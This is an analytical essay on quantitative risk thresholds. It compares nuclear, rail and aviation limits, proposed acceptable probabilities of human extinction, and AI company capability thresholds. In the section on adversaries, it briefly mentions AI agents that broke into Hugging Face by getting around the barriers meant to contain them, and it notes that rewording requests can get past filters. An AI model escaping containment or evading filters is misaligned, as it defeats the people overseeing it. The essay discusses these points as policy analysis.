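Operators have to show that any risk between the lines is ALARP. Suppose a rail route has two possible accidents. One would kill 10 people and has a frequency of 20 in a million a year, and the other would kill 1,000 and has a frequency of 2 in a million a year. Accidents that kill 10 or more people have a combined frequency of 22 in a million, well below the upper limit of 100 in a million. But the frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 or more is twice the upper limit of 1 in a million, so the route fails.

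Under these lines, an accident that kills ten times as many people may happen only a tenth as often. The Dutch nuclear limit is steeper and cuts the permitted probability a hundredfold for each tenfold rise in deaths. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the permitted yearly probabilities as 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. The Dutch regulator therefore treats one accident that kills 1,000 people as much worse than 100 accidents that kill ten each.

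### What a limit has to specify

A limit of "one in a million" can't be interpreted without knowing the period, the people at risk and the harms that count. To compare an airliner's limit per flight-hour with a reactor's limit per year, we need to know how many hours the airliner flies in a year. Averaging can also hide danger. In its consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), the regulator ONR warns operators not to justify a short period of high risk mainly by averaging it over a longer one.

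Measuring risk per kilometre causes a similar problem. If two rail routes each have a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a fatal accident, but one is ten times as long, the longer route looks ten times as safe per kilometre. The Federal Railroad Administration report therefore recommends judging the whole route.

Averaging a risk over people who aren't exposed to it makes it look smaller. HSE gives the example of hang-gliding, which might kill one Briton in 20 million, a figure that is useless to anyone who goes hang-gliding. US nuclear regulators calculate individual risk for people within one mile of a plant and societal risk for people within 50 miles.

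Commercial space launch shows why it matters which harms a risk limit covers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used to set separate limits for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast, each at 30 expected casualties per million launches. In 2016 it replaced them with a single combined limit of 100 per million. Koessler and colleagues point out that this left the overall limit about the same, since the three old limits added up to 90. But someone who compared the old debris limit with the new combined one might think the FAA had become three times as lenient.

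A measure of risk may need to specify how it weighs different kinds of death. A fatal accident typically shortens the victim's life by about 35 years and a cancer caused by radiation by about 15, so HSE says counting these deaths equally exaggerates the importance of those from radiation.

Finally, a regulator has to say whether a limit covers one source of risk or all of them. If ten plants each pose a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk to the same person, that person's total risk is about 1 in 1,000. The risks from ten AI companies would add up in the same way, even if each company kept to its own limit.

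### Limits in use

| Activity | Harm | Period | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airliners | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | Flight-hour | 1 in a billion |
| UK nuclear sites | Death of a member of the public | Year | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| UK nuclear sites | An accident that kills 100 or more | Year | Unacceptable above 1 in 100,000; broadly acceptable below 1 in 10 million |
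| US reactors | Damage to the core | Reactor-year | 1 in 10,000 |
| US reactors | A large release of radioactivity | Reactor-year | 1 in a million |
| US space launches | Casualties among the public | Launch | 1 expected per 10,000 launches |

The UK figures come from ONR's 2026 draft, though the limits on individual risk originated with HSE. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* gives the figures for American reactors and describes the core-damage figure as a requirement, but according to the Federal Railroad Administration report it is only an objective. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals, a plant should also add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of dying in an accident or from cancer.

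These limits still allow some failures. A failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour would happen about once a century in a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year. A country with 100 reactors, each exactly at the American figure, should also expect a damaged core about once a century.

Regulators agree much less about large accidents than about individual deaths. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable yearly likelihood ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The higher limit is Britain's for transporting dangerous substances, and the lower is Switzerland's for fixed installations and tunnels. Some of the difference may reflect what each limit covers, since a country's transport network can fail in far more places than one installation can. Still, limits that differ by a factor of 100,000 don't give AI policymakers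 a standard they could simply adopt from safety engineering.

### Three ways to choose the number

Regulators can look at the risks people already accept. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr compared the risks of various activities with their benefits. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them.

HSE reasoned similarly. It set the limit for workers at a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000, because that was the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. It then judged that the limit for the public should be at least ten times stricter, which gives 1 in 10,000, about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. If HSE had applied Starr's factor of 1,000 to the workers' limit instead, the public's limit would have been 1 in a million, the level it treats as broadly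 acceptable.

Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues criticised this method in their book *Acceptable Risk* (1981). People's behaviour doesn't show which risks they accept unless they know the risks and have a real choice. A miner may not know how dangerous the mine is, or may have no other way to earn a living. The method also assumes that past levels of risk were right, but people may have put up with them only because nobody had offered anything safer.

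The most common way to set a risk limit is to copy another industry's, according to Koessler and colleagues. This may explain why so many regulators use the same limit for individual risk, 1 in a million a year. If so, their agreement is weak evidence that the limit is right, because they didn't reach it independently.

Fischhoff and colleagues object to a universal number mainly because people accept or reject whole options, which come with benefits, costs and alternatives as well as risks. Someone might reasonably accept a 1 in 1,000 risk for a life-saving operation and refuse a far smaller one for a slightly cheaper kettle. A regulator that copies a number from another decision ignores the benefits and alternatives that justified it there.

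Michael Barnes, who led the inquiry into the proposed Hinkley Point C nuclear station, wanted the risk to any member of the public to be no more than 1 in 100,000 a year. HSE adopted that figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because designers could achieve it, but refused to make it the limit for every industrial plant.

Weighing costs and benefits deals with this objection directly, but few regulators have done it systematically. International shipping regulators are an exception. They calculated aviation's economic benefit per death, using airlines' revenue as the measure, and applied the ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue would miss benefits such as scientific discoveries.

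The sums are even harder for large accidents. HSE considered multiplying the full cost of each possible nuclear accident by its probability and adding up the results, but it had no satisfactory way to put a price on lost lives, abandoned land and political shock. Fischhoff and colleagues add that such an analysis can make value judgements look technical. A favourable total also doesn't show who gains and who loses, so a project can pass even if all the risk falls on people who get nothing from it.

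Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that no single method was good enough to settle which risks are acceptable. HSE likewise left it to Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks. Behrens and Özcan found that in the nuclear, food, medicine and aviation industries, governments commonly decide what is acceptable, and companies have to show that they meet the standard.

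### The five per cent rule as a yearly risk

To compare Turchin's rule with these limits, we have to convert a chance that dangerous AI arrives into a chance that a person dies. An arrival probability of 5% over ten years is about 0.5% a year. Suppose that one arrival in ten promptly led to a catastrophe that killed everyone. Each person's risk would be

0.5% × 1/10 = 0.05%, or 5 in 10,000 a year.

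That is five times the level at which British regulators consider a risk to the public unacceptable, and 500 times the level they consider broadly acceptable. The result depends on the one-in-ten assumption, which nobody can check, so other values are worth trying.

| Share of arrivals that kill everyone | Each person's yearly risk | Multiple of the unacceptable level | Multiple of the broadly acceptable level |
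|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 200 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 500 |
| 3% | 1 in 6,700 | 1.5 | 150 |
| 2% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.38% | 1 in 53,000 | 0.19 | 19 |
| 0.02% | 1 in a million | 0.01 | 1 |

The 3% and 0.38% rows use the chances of extinction by AI this century given by AI experts and superforecasters, respectively, in the 2022 tournament. Those forecasts allow for the possibility that dangerous AI never arrives, so the chance of extinction if it does arrive should be at least as high. On the AI experts' figure, the five per cent rule allows an unacceptable risk. On the superforecasters' figure, the risk is in the tolerable band, where a nuclear operator would still have to show that it had done everything reasonably practicable. The risk would be broadly acceptable only if dangerous AI, once it arrived, had at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing everyone.

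The period also matters. Turchin's survey line reaches 5% in four years instead of ten, so under the same one-in-ten assumption, each person's risk is 12.5 times the unacceptable level.

The gap remains even if the 5% is read as a trigger for action, because nuclear regulators have a trigger too. ONR's inspectors look for further improvements only when the risk is above the lower boundary, which ONR calls the "regulatory focus level". Under the one-in-ten assumption, Turchin's trigger is 500 times as high as ONR's.

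Judging by individual risk alone can also make a catastrophe seem minor. Suppose that one arrival in ten killed ten million people instead of everyone. In a world of eight billion, the average person's risk would be about 0.6 in a million a year, which is broadly acceptable. Yet the yearly chance of the catastrophe would still be 5 in 10,000. ONR's draft treats anything above 1 in 100,000 as unacceptable for an accident at one site that kills only 100 people.

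Righetti's estimates for bioterrorism show the same contrast. With strong AI help for attackers, the mean toll of about 80,000 deaths a year works out to a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 for the average person, well inside the tolerable band. But he puts the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people at about 1%. That is ten times the 1 in 1,000 that HSE suggested as the most society would tolerate for a major disaster. HSE had single-country cases in mind, the Thames Barrier and the chemical works at Canvey Island, so the comparison is inexact, but the individual risk alone is clearly too reassuring.

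### Where the comparison with AI weakens

Safety engineers rely on records of failure. If something has run for *n* years without an accident, then as a rough rule we can be 95% confident that its yearly accident rate is below 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 this way would take 30,000 years without an accident. Reactor designers avoid this problem by measuring how often pumps, valves and other parts fail and combining the results, but a large AI model has no comparable parts with known failure rates.

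Nuclear regulators had a milder version of this difficulty with ordinary software. A program can receive too many combinations of inputs to test them all, and in 1992 HSE thought nobody could justifiably claim that a program's chance of failure per use was below 1 in 10,000. It therefore insisted on a simpler, hard-wired shutdown system as a backup. The nearest equivalent for AI might be cutting off a model's power, which would not help if someone had already copied the model or used its advice.

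A reactor also has a fixed design, and its operator must update the safety case when the plant changes. An AI model's abilities can change after release, and companies replace their models every few months. A risk estimate could be out of date before a regulator finished checking it.

Dangerous AI could also expose everyone, whereas the British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year protects the few people most exposed to a plant. Most of the population faces a far smaller risk. If all eight billion people ran a risk of 1 in 10,000, an average of 800,000 would die each year. At 1 in a million, the average would still be 8,000. A limit that is reasonable for a plant's neighbours is therefore too lenient for the whole world, even if killing all of humanity is no worse than the sum of the individual deaths.

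Adversaries are the hardest problem because, unlike a faulty valve, they look for the moment when a failure would do the most harm. Even if a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, a determined person can keep rewording a request until it gets through. ONR says it does not use its numerical framework for security because an "intelligent adversary" plans deliberately, which makes the risk unsuitable for the kind of estimate that works for accidents. It instead considers the current threat, how attractive and vulnerable the target is, and how bad the consequences would be.

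That exclusion would cover the use of AI to make weapons. It might also cover AI that acts on its own, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face got around the barriers meant to contain them. If so, Britain's nuclear regulator would not apply its own limits to either of the main routes to catastrophe. A regulator could still use those limits to judge how safe AI ought to be, but it would need other evidence to decide whether a particular system was safe enough.

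## How small a chance of human extinction could be acceptable

Safety regulators limit the risk of accidents that nearly all of humanity would survive. Few people have named a limit for a risk to all of humanity, and their limits range from 97% down to one in ten billion trillion.

### Compton's three in a million

The earliest recorded limit comes from the physicist Arthur Compton, who led one of the main laboratories of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Some of the project's scientists worried that the bomb's heat might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck recalled Compton telling her that he would have stopped if the chance of this had been more than about three in a million. She added that the calculated figure was slightly lower.

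AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* contrasts this account with a denial from Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division and insisted in 1976 that there had never been any such probability because ignition was impossible. The physicist Adrian Kent also doubts the number. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he points out that the project's report argued convincingly against ignition but gave no probability and recommended further work. When he asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up and that it was far too large.

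Compton lived for three years after Buck's article appeared and, as far as Kent knows, never corrected it. Three in a million is therefore probably a fair record of the risk Compton would accept, though it is worthless as an estimate of the actual risk. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, so his limit implied about 7,000 expected deaths. He also told Buck that it would be better to live as slaves of the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, which is hard to reconcile with accepting any chance at all.

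### Kent's limits for a particle collider

In 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States was about to start a new particle collider, some people feared that it might produce "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert everything they touched into more strangelets until they had consumed the planet. Two groups of physicists replied that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars, and used this to calculate upper limits on the risk. One group put the risk below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life and called that limit safe. The other at first said a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left a comfortable margin of error, but withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it.

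Kent multiplied the limits by the world's population, which was then six billion. Even a limit of 2 in 100 million allows 120 expected deaths, and he thought no government would approve a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. The limits by themselves, which were all he was judging, were therefore not reassuring. The true risk may well have been zero, since the physicists had calculated only how large it could be.

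To find a better limit, he started from British guidance that nuclear waste operators should keep reducing the risk to the most exposed people until it was below 1 in a million a year. He assumed that a typical accident of this kind would kill about five people. A catastrophe that killed six billion would be roughly a billion times as bad, so he divided the limit by a billion and concluded that the yearly risk should be well below 10⁻¹⁵.

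That figure doesn't count future generations. If ten billion people are alive at any time, each lives for 100 years and humanity lasts another billion years, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. This is ten million times the number of people alive at once, so Kent's limit falls to 10⁻²² a year.

The division by a billion is the step most open to challenge. The waste guidance limits the risk to each exposed person, and applying that limit to everyone on Earth would allow a 1 in a million yearly chance of extinction. Kent instead holds the expected number of deaths constant. Regulators who set separate limits for large accidents do something similar. If we extend the limit lines recommended for American railways to eight billion deaths, a yearly risk is unacceptable above about 10⁻¹³ and acceptable below about 10⁻¹⁵. The latter is almost exactly Kent's first figure. Nobody designed those lines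 for extinction, but the match suggests that his reasoning is less unusual than his numbers make it seem.

Turchin overstates Kent's paper by reading it as saying that even the smallest such risk is unacceptable. Both of Kent's limits are above zero, and Kent concedes that an experiment's benefits might justify a looser limit. But the mistake hardly affects Turchin's own argument, because with his 1.25% yearly chance of AGI, the yearly risk would be about 12 times Kent's first limit even if AGI had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing extinction.

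Some people involved in collider policy preferred to compare the risk with the chance that a giant asteroid wipes out humanity, which is perhaps 1 in a billion each year. On this view, a smaller artificial risk is acceptable. Kent disagrees because an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one, just as an industry that killed 10,000 people a year couldn't justify those deaths by pointing out that everyone dies eventually.

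### Why a stated one in a billion is not one in a billion

Setting a very low limit is easier than showing that a project meets it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a scientific report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

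*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* given *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* given not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument contains a serious flaw, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. For that reader, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million, which is nearly all of the total risk and about a thousand times the reported figure.

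The chance that the report has a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. One of the collider arguments needed about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%.

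The collider's safety analysis overlooked the fact that observers can exist only on planets that have survived, which makes the Earth's survival weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed this. They corrected for it and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year, but that figure also depends on an argument that could be wrong.

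An error could also mean that the true risk is lower than reported, but a risk of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. Ord and colleagues also consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They reply that nobody knows of a way that dropping a pencil could end the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

Using several independent safety arguments reduces the risk of relying on a flawed one. If three arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a billion. The later safety case for CERN's Large Hadron Collider had this structure, with each argument covering the possibility that the previous one failed.

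Kent's limits look unattainable by comparison. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000 when an argument is flawed, then meeting a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ requires the chance of a flaw to be below one in a trillion. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent calls even a one in a million chance of error alarmingly high on a question of global catastrophe.

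AI has no theory as reliable as particle physics. A developer might claim that a model has a one in a million chance of causing extinction. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of extinction if it is, the overall risk is about one in 1,000. This correction matters much less to someone who already puts the risk at 5%, because that estimate could be too high or too low.

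### The economic case for accepting some risk

Kent's limits leave out what people might gain. Suppose society faces a single choice about whether to use a powerful AI. Let *U*₀ be wellbeing without it and *U*₁ be wellbeing with it if all goes well, and give extinction a value of zero. With a probability *p* of extinction, the gamble is worth (1 − *p*) × *U*₁. It beats doing without the AI as long as

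*p* < 1 − *U*₀/*U*₁.

The break-even risk of extinction depends on how much better AI could make life. It is just under 5% if AI would make life 5% better, and 50% if AI would make life twice as good.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones first imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of causing extinction for each year it runs. He admits he made up the 1%. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. That ratio rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. In this model, society should run the AI until the ratio reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

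How soon that happens depends on how fast extra income loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. Society would run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much wellbeing as the one before. Society would stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, and accept a 4% chance of extinction. If the AI is twice as dangerous, growth divided by risk is only five, and the value of life is already higher than that, so society should not switch the AI on.

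Jones's second model is a one-time gamble like the one above. Without AI, income grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. He calculates the highest extinction risk worth taking for several kinds of success.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited income | Unlimited income and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
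| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Unlimited income is worth little when γ is 2. On a scale where life at today's income scores 6, no amount of money can raise the score above 7. Ordinary growth would provide about half of that gain anyway, so life without AI scores 6.5 on average, and the break-even risk is 1 − 6.5/7, or 7.1%.

Longer life has no such ceiling in the model. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and the extra years count as much as the years that extinction would take away, so the limit in the bottom row rises from 1.9% to 26.5%. The top row is the least persuasive. As γ falls to 1, the model implies that people should accept any risk short of certain death in return for unlimited income, which Jones himself finds unappealing.

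With γ at 2 and unlimited income, giving more weight to the future through a much lower discount rate cuts the limit from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because future people would enjoy the longer lives too. Anyone using these numbers therefore needs to know whether AI would extend life, which can't be determined through economics.

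### Bostrom's surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the argument about longer life much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to about 1,400 years by keeping their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it would then increase life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

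Most of that figure comes from the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the same formula would give 33%.

Bostrom then allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate today, *m*₁ the rate after success and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. In his basic model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

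Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If safety work halves it every year, the best plan in the model is to wait about four years and launch at a risk of 3.4%. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, the wait is over nine years and the risk at launch is 19%. But if it removes only a hundredth each year, the best plan is to launch at once with a 50% chance of killing everyone, because people would die of other causes faster than the AI became safer.

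Later versions of his analysis add discounting, better quality of life and a dislike of gambling with one's life. In these versions, it is often best to move quickly until AGI exists, then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. Researchers could learn the most during that pause because they would have the real system to study. He says his analysis doesn't by itself imply any particular policy.

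The mathematician Olle Häggström, appalled, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom counts only people alive today, ignores what they want and never mentions their consent. Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom lets the probability of doom stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, the model would justify killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years, slightly more than 40.

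Bostrom replied in the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that concern for existing people may be one part of a more complex ethical view, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it also means that the 97% limit applies to someone who cares only about the expected lifespans of people now alive, and hardly anyone does.

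### Objections to gambling with everyone

Extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing. According to *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, Bostrom himself argued in an earlier essay, *Astronomical Waste*, that speeding up technology might save billions of lives, but extinction would rule out vastly more. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) cites an estimate of 10¹⁶ future people on Earth. On that estimate, a one in a million chance of extinction amounts to ten billion expected deaths.

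Critics doubt that people who may never exist can lose anything. Another problem is that some estimates of the future population are so large that an extinction risk of 10⁻³⁰ would still mean trillions of lives lost in expectation, which would make even crossing a street too dangerous. Häggström is sympathetic to the argument from future lives but now considers it unnecessary, since the eight billion people alive today are reason enough for caution. Kent offers a simpler test, asking whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. Someone who answers yes already gives future people a lot of weight.

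Consent is a separate problem, because a patient agrees to the risk of surgery, while a few companies would be deciding for everyone. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the companies, the driver asks his passengers first. Giving every person on Earth a veto would block all large projects, so Häggström asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

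Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that people endanger others without permission whenever they drive to work or pass on the flu. He is right that imposing a risk can't always be wrong. But drivers mostly impose small risks on one another, under traffic laws that voters can change, and an extinction risk has none of those features. A majority vote would not fully solve the problem, because people's interests differ. Bostrom's reasoning implies that the old, the sick and the poor should want superintelligence sooner than the young and comfortable do, and a vote would let one group risk the other's lives.

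The break-even formula also compares using AI now only with never using it. If society could wait, a risk far below break-even may still be a bad one to take. Suppose life without AI is worth 100 and life with it is worth 200, so that using AI now is better than never using it at any risk below 50%. At a 20% risk, using it now is worth 160. If ten years of safety work would cut the risk to 5%, and the delay would reduce the value of success to 190, waiting is worth 180.5.

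Jones's models don't include the option of waiting. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, added pauses to them and, after correcting an error in his code in 2025, found that a pause was best in some cases. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the danger of launching against the other dangers that build up while people wait, and was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be worth taking. He also found that people who care only about their own survival should accept more risk.

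The case against waiting is partly practical. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as pushing AI work into military programmes or to less careful countries, or becoming a permanent ban. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but unless a well-run pause is impossible, they don't show that launching at a high risk is better.

Some people would avoid this arithmetic and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That rule seems to forbid building superintelligence, but it gives no clear answer if humanity could also die out without it, for example in a pandemic that AI would have prevented. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends a more moderate rule, under which larger possible disasters justify precautions at lower probabilities. The usual objection is that anyone could then stop anything by claiming it might cause a big enough disaster. The paper replies that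 the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This answers the objection for AI, but the rule still has no minimum probability for other cases.

### How far apart the answers are

Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction by AI that a person would accept, and put his own at 2%. Aaronson reasons that humanity faces many other threats and that AI might save us from them. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths.

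Häggström won't say what chance of extinction he would accept, except that it is far below the current risk, which he judges to be in double digits. He warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If 35 releases each carried a 2% risk, the chance that at least one caused extinction would be 51%. He also guesses that most people would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000.

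| Who | Highest acceptable chance of extinction | Covers |
|---|---|---|
| Kent, counting future lives | 10⁻²² | One year |
| Kent, counting present lives | 10⁻¹⁵ | One year |
| Compton, as Buck reported | 3 in a million | The atomic bomb project |
| Jones, γ = 3, faster growth only | 1.9% | One decision |
| Aaronson | 2% | AI development as a whole |
| Jones, γ = 3, longer lives too | 26.5% | One decision |
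| Bostrom's simplest model | 97% | One decision |

The limits span about 22 powers of ten. Counting future generations accounts for seven of them in Kent's calculation, and longer life accounts for fewer than two, between Jones's 1.9% and Bostrom's 97%. The other 13 are between Kent's 10⁻¹⁵ and Jones's 1.9%. Some of that gap exists because Kent's limit is yearly and Jones's applies to a single decision, but even adding up Kent's yearly risk over a century would close only two powers of ten.

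The limits therefore differ mostly according to whether the people at risk stand to benefit. Kent took his from limits for nuclear waste, which brings almost no benefit to people living nearby, while Jones and Bostrom assume that everyone at risk would share in an enormous benefit. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. If only the lives of people alive today count, an AI that ended those deaths would offset Aaronson's 160 million expected deaths in less than three years.

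A large benefit justifies a risk only if people can't get the benefit without the risk. A medical AI can be useful without helping strangers make a pandemic virus. Evo 2's developers reduced that danger by excluding human viruses from its training data. When developers can reduce a danger this easily, Jones's and Bostrom's percentages don't justify leaving it in place.

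## The thresholds that AI companies and laws use

The leading AI companies have policies that list abilities that would make them add safeguards to a model, but they have not published the chance of catastrophe they would accept. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these company policies became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### Compute, capability and risk

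A compute threshold depends on how many calculations a developer uses to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. Developers can measure this number easily and predict it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. A small model trained on virus genomes could help an attacker more than a huge one trained on novels. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute only to choose which models to examine more closely.

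A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. For example, a model might reach the threshold when it can guide a science graduate through making a known virus. Developers can test for abilities, which indicate danger more directly than compute does. But these tests don't measure how many people would misuse the model or how well the world could defend itself.

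A risk threshold sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as 1,200 extra expected deaths a year. It directly addresses what the public cares about, but nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to know when a model has crossed one. Risk thresholds are easy to confuse with capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues note that OpenAI used to call its capability thresholds "risk thresholds", although it defined them without any likelihood of harm.

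### From a number of deaths to a test result

Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much harm to tolerate. It then maps the paths from a model's abilities to that harm, finds the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and works out which safeguards would reduce it enough. The company relies mainly on the capability threshold to decide whether to release a model, because test results are much less uncertain than risk estimates.

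For example, Righetti used a model of bioterrorism to estimate that deaths would rise by about 12,000 a year if AI let 10 percentage points more science graduates make a known virus and also helped attackers plan. If a regulator would tolerate 1,200 extra deaths a year, and deaths rose in proportion to the share of graduates who gained the ability, the capability threshold would be AI that let one percentage point more graduates make the virus.

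A trial like Active Site's, with 153 people, couldn't detect such a small effect. With groups of that size and the trial's 6.6% success rate without AI, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if AI raised the success rate by about 16 points. On the same proportional assumption, a rise that large would mean about 19,000 extra deaths a year. To have the same chance of detecting a one-point rise, they would need about 10,000 people in each group. A developer that wanted to stay within the limit would have to treat its model as over the threshold long before a trial could show that it was.

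The proportional assumption is a simplification. Help with planning could cause deaths even if nobody's laboratory skills improved, and Righetti assumed that people would become more willing to attack as their chances of success improved. The 12,000 is also the difference between two medians. Using the difference between the means, about 70,000, would cut the limit to less than 0.2 percentage points.

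Safeguards let a more capable model meet the same limit. Biosecurity experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the extra risk from AI. With that reduction, a model with the full 10-point effect would add 1,200 deaths and just meet the regulator's limit. This is why a company whose model crosses a capability threshold usually has to add safeguards rather than abandon the model.

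### Arguments for and against risk thresholds

The main argument for risk thresholds is that they measure harm to the public. They also use the same unit for different dangers, so a company could notice that it was spending heavily on a small cyber risk and neglecting a large biological one. They leave companies free to find cheaper safeguards, because regulators don't have to prescribe any.

Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to talk itself into releasing a model. A company that has just paid to train a model has a strong incentive to decide that the model's risk is acceptable, however large it is.

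Most arguments against risk thresholds are about how hard it is to estimate the risk. There are few past incidents to learn from, and developers don't fully understand why their models fail. Companies know what their models can do, but governments know more about potential attackers, so neither has all the information needed. General-purpose AI also has too many uses for anyone to foresee them all, so regulators would have to specify which harms count toward a threshold.

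A strict limit would also tempt companies to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors to judge different steps, such as obtaining materials or releasing a weapon. They admit that choosing the limit requires difficult value judgements, including how much future generations matter, but companies already make those judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

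They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. If a company's estimate exceeded the threshold, it might have to tell its board or regulator, or run more tests. This is sensible while estimates are as uncertain as Righetti's. But a threshold that only informs decisions is easier to ignore, so it protects less against self-serving reasoning.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, similarly argues for setting "good, not perfect" thresholds now, while data are scarce. Its recommendations also cover deception, discrimination and economic disruption, which are hard to express as a number of deaths.

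### Company policies in late 2026

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless the companies adequately reduced them. They could define these thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or other factors, and they have mostly chosen capabilities.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 safety policies that companies had published, using 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. No company had expressed its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, but *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still doesn't give an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

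| Company | Biology threshold | AI research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Gives novices "meaningful" help to make known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
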